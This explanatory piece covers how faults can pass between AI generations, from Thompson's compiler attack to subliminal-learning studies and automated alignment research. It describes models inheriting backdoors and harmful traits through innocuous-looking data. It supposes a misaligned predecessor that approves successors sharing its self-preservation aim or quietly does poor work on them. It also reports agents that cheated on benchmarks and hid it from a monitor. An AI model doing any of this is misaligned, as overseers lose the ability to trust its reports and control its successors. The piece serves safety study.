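Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an inherited fault of this kind in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). It concerned compilers, the programs that translate source code, which people can read, into the machine code that computers run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson's attack had three steps:

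1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Compile and install this compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

Every compiler built with the altered one inherits the attack, and so do their descendants. Someone could read all the source code of the login program and of every compiler in the line without finding anything wrong.

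David A. Wheeler's remedy, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, uses an unrelated compiler. The investigator uses it to compile the suspect compiler's clean source code. The resulting compiler, X, will have different machine code from the suspect but should do the same job, because both come from the same source. The investigator then compiles that source again with X to produce Y. If the suspect really is what its source code produces when it compiles itself, Y should match the suspect bit for bit. If Thompson's attack is present, the two will differ. The unrelated compiler may have faults, as long as it does not contain a matching attack.

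A model that trains other models can pass on a fault without it appearing in anything people read, as Thompson's compilers could. Wheeler's remedy, which compares the results from two compilers, works much less well for models. Two untampered compilers should lead to the same final binary, but two untampered models will write different training data and produce different successors, so a mismatch is no longer a sign of tampering. A programmer can also read the source code of a login program and see what it should do, whereas nobody can work out from a set of training examples exactly how the resulting model should behave. If developers recorded the data and controlled every source of randomness, they could repeat the training and confirm that the weights came from that data, but this would help only if they could tell that the data was clean.

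### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. Then they trained the same model without that instruction, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

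The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with none before training and less than 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers.

A very simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is the weighted sum w · x. Student and teacher both start with weights w, and the teacher acquires its trait through a change Δ, so its weights are w + Δ. On any input x, the student's output falls short of the teacher's by Δ · x. Training reduces the gap by moving the student's weights by a small multiple of

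(Δ · x) x

The component of this step along Δ is proportional to (Δ · x)², which is never negative. Whatever x is about, imitating the teacher therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait, unless Δ · x is zero, in which case it moves neither towards the trait nor away from it. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for networks in general, provided that the student and teacher share a starting point and the step is small enough. The argument does not apply to a student that starts from different weights, because it may store the same concepts elsewhere.

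In the original experiments, transfer depended on this shared start. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this dependence more finely by varying the random starting weights and the order of the original training data in versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million weights. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of any comparison student, and the typical size of the increase among those students.

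| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect was usually tiny. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a richer signal that developers increasingly use, traits also passed between different models, and the effect was not consistently stronger between identical ones. A teacher from another family gives some protection if the student is trained only on the teacher's text, but perhaps little if it is trained on the probabilities.

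A fondness for owls is much simpler than a hidden goal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits also pass to students that share the teacher's base model. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, so it had picked up part of a backdoor, including the trigger. In another test, the researchers steered a teacher's activations towards cheating at a chess task that it could win only by tampering with the game. The student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The students always showed the traits less strongly than their teachers did.

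Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains an adapter instead of the whole network. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given with each prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in its training, but in 12.9 per cent without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with this kind of shortcut, and argues that the student mainly learns to add one fixed direction to its activations.

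Neither account seems complete. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect in Pythia while training all the weights. Dubiński and colleagues used unrelated text to teach a student model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. The best fixed direction they found reached only 48.8 per cent. The effect is fragile, but it is not just an artifact of one training method.

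An AI system could unintentionally pass a disposition to its successor through training data that seems harmless to human readers and passes automatic filters. Developers who want to limit this risk need to record which models wrote which data, and audit those models as well as the data. An auditing model trained on the output of the model it audits might share that model's faults, even if nobody copied any weights.

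### What a misaligned predecessor would approve

A predecessor may also influence its successor on purpose. Suppose a planning system secretly aims to keep itself and systems like it running, and its overseers ask it to check the next version. It has a reason to approve a successor that shares this aim and to reject one with the goals its overseers intended, perhaps by inventing a fault. Its approval is evidence that the successor shares its goals, which is reassuring only if the predecessor was itself aligned. A rejection is equally hard to interpret unless the system cites a fault that the overseers can confirm.

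The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a misaligned system might not want a more capable successor. It would face the same problem that people face with AI, because the successor might have different goals and enough power to override its predecessor's. If nobody knows how to ensure that a new system has the intended goals, the misaligned system doesn't know either, and it may prefer to stay as it is.

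The argument is plausible for a system that cares about the distant future and can refuse to help. It is weaker if the system expects its developers to build a successor anyway, since it would prefer a successor that shares some of its goals to one that shares none. Subliminal learning weakens the argument further, because writing the successor's training data might be an easy, though unreliable, way to pass goals on. Overseers might also not notice that a system is reluctant, because it could do poor work on building the successor, which looks much like ordinary failure.

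### Models that already align other models

Current models can do useful alignment work on other models when there is a good way to measure success. In an experiment from April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. A weaker predecessor might have to supervise a stronger successor in much the same way. The score was 0 if the student did no better than its teacher and 1 if the student reached its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two people reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

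A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, one fault at a time to reduce in a small model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and saw its score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

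(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

so a model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks by multiplying n scores together and taking the nth root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then give 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.63, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one benchmark.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. These methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas.

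In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates or public data. The rules barred agents from training a model on their own output or that of other leading models, which also blocked the most direct route for subliminal learning.

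These results show that a model can improve its successor's behaviour on faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly for safety, because a benchmark tests whether a method works, and a persuasive but mistaken agent can't argue its way to a better score. They contrast these faults with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where no such test exists. Detecting a hidden goal is one of those harder problems. Anthropic also notes that some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

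Some agents cheated despite clear scores and strict rules. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others concealed that they had used benchmark data. The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.
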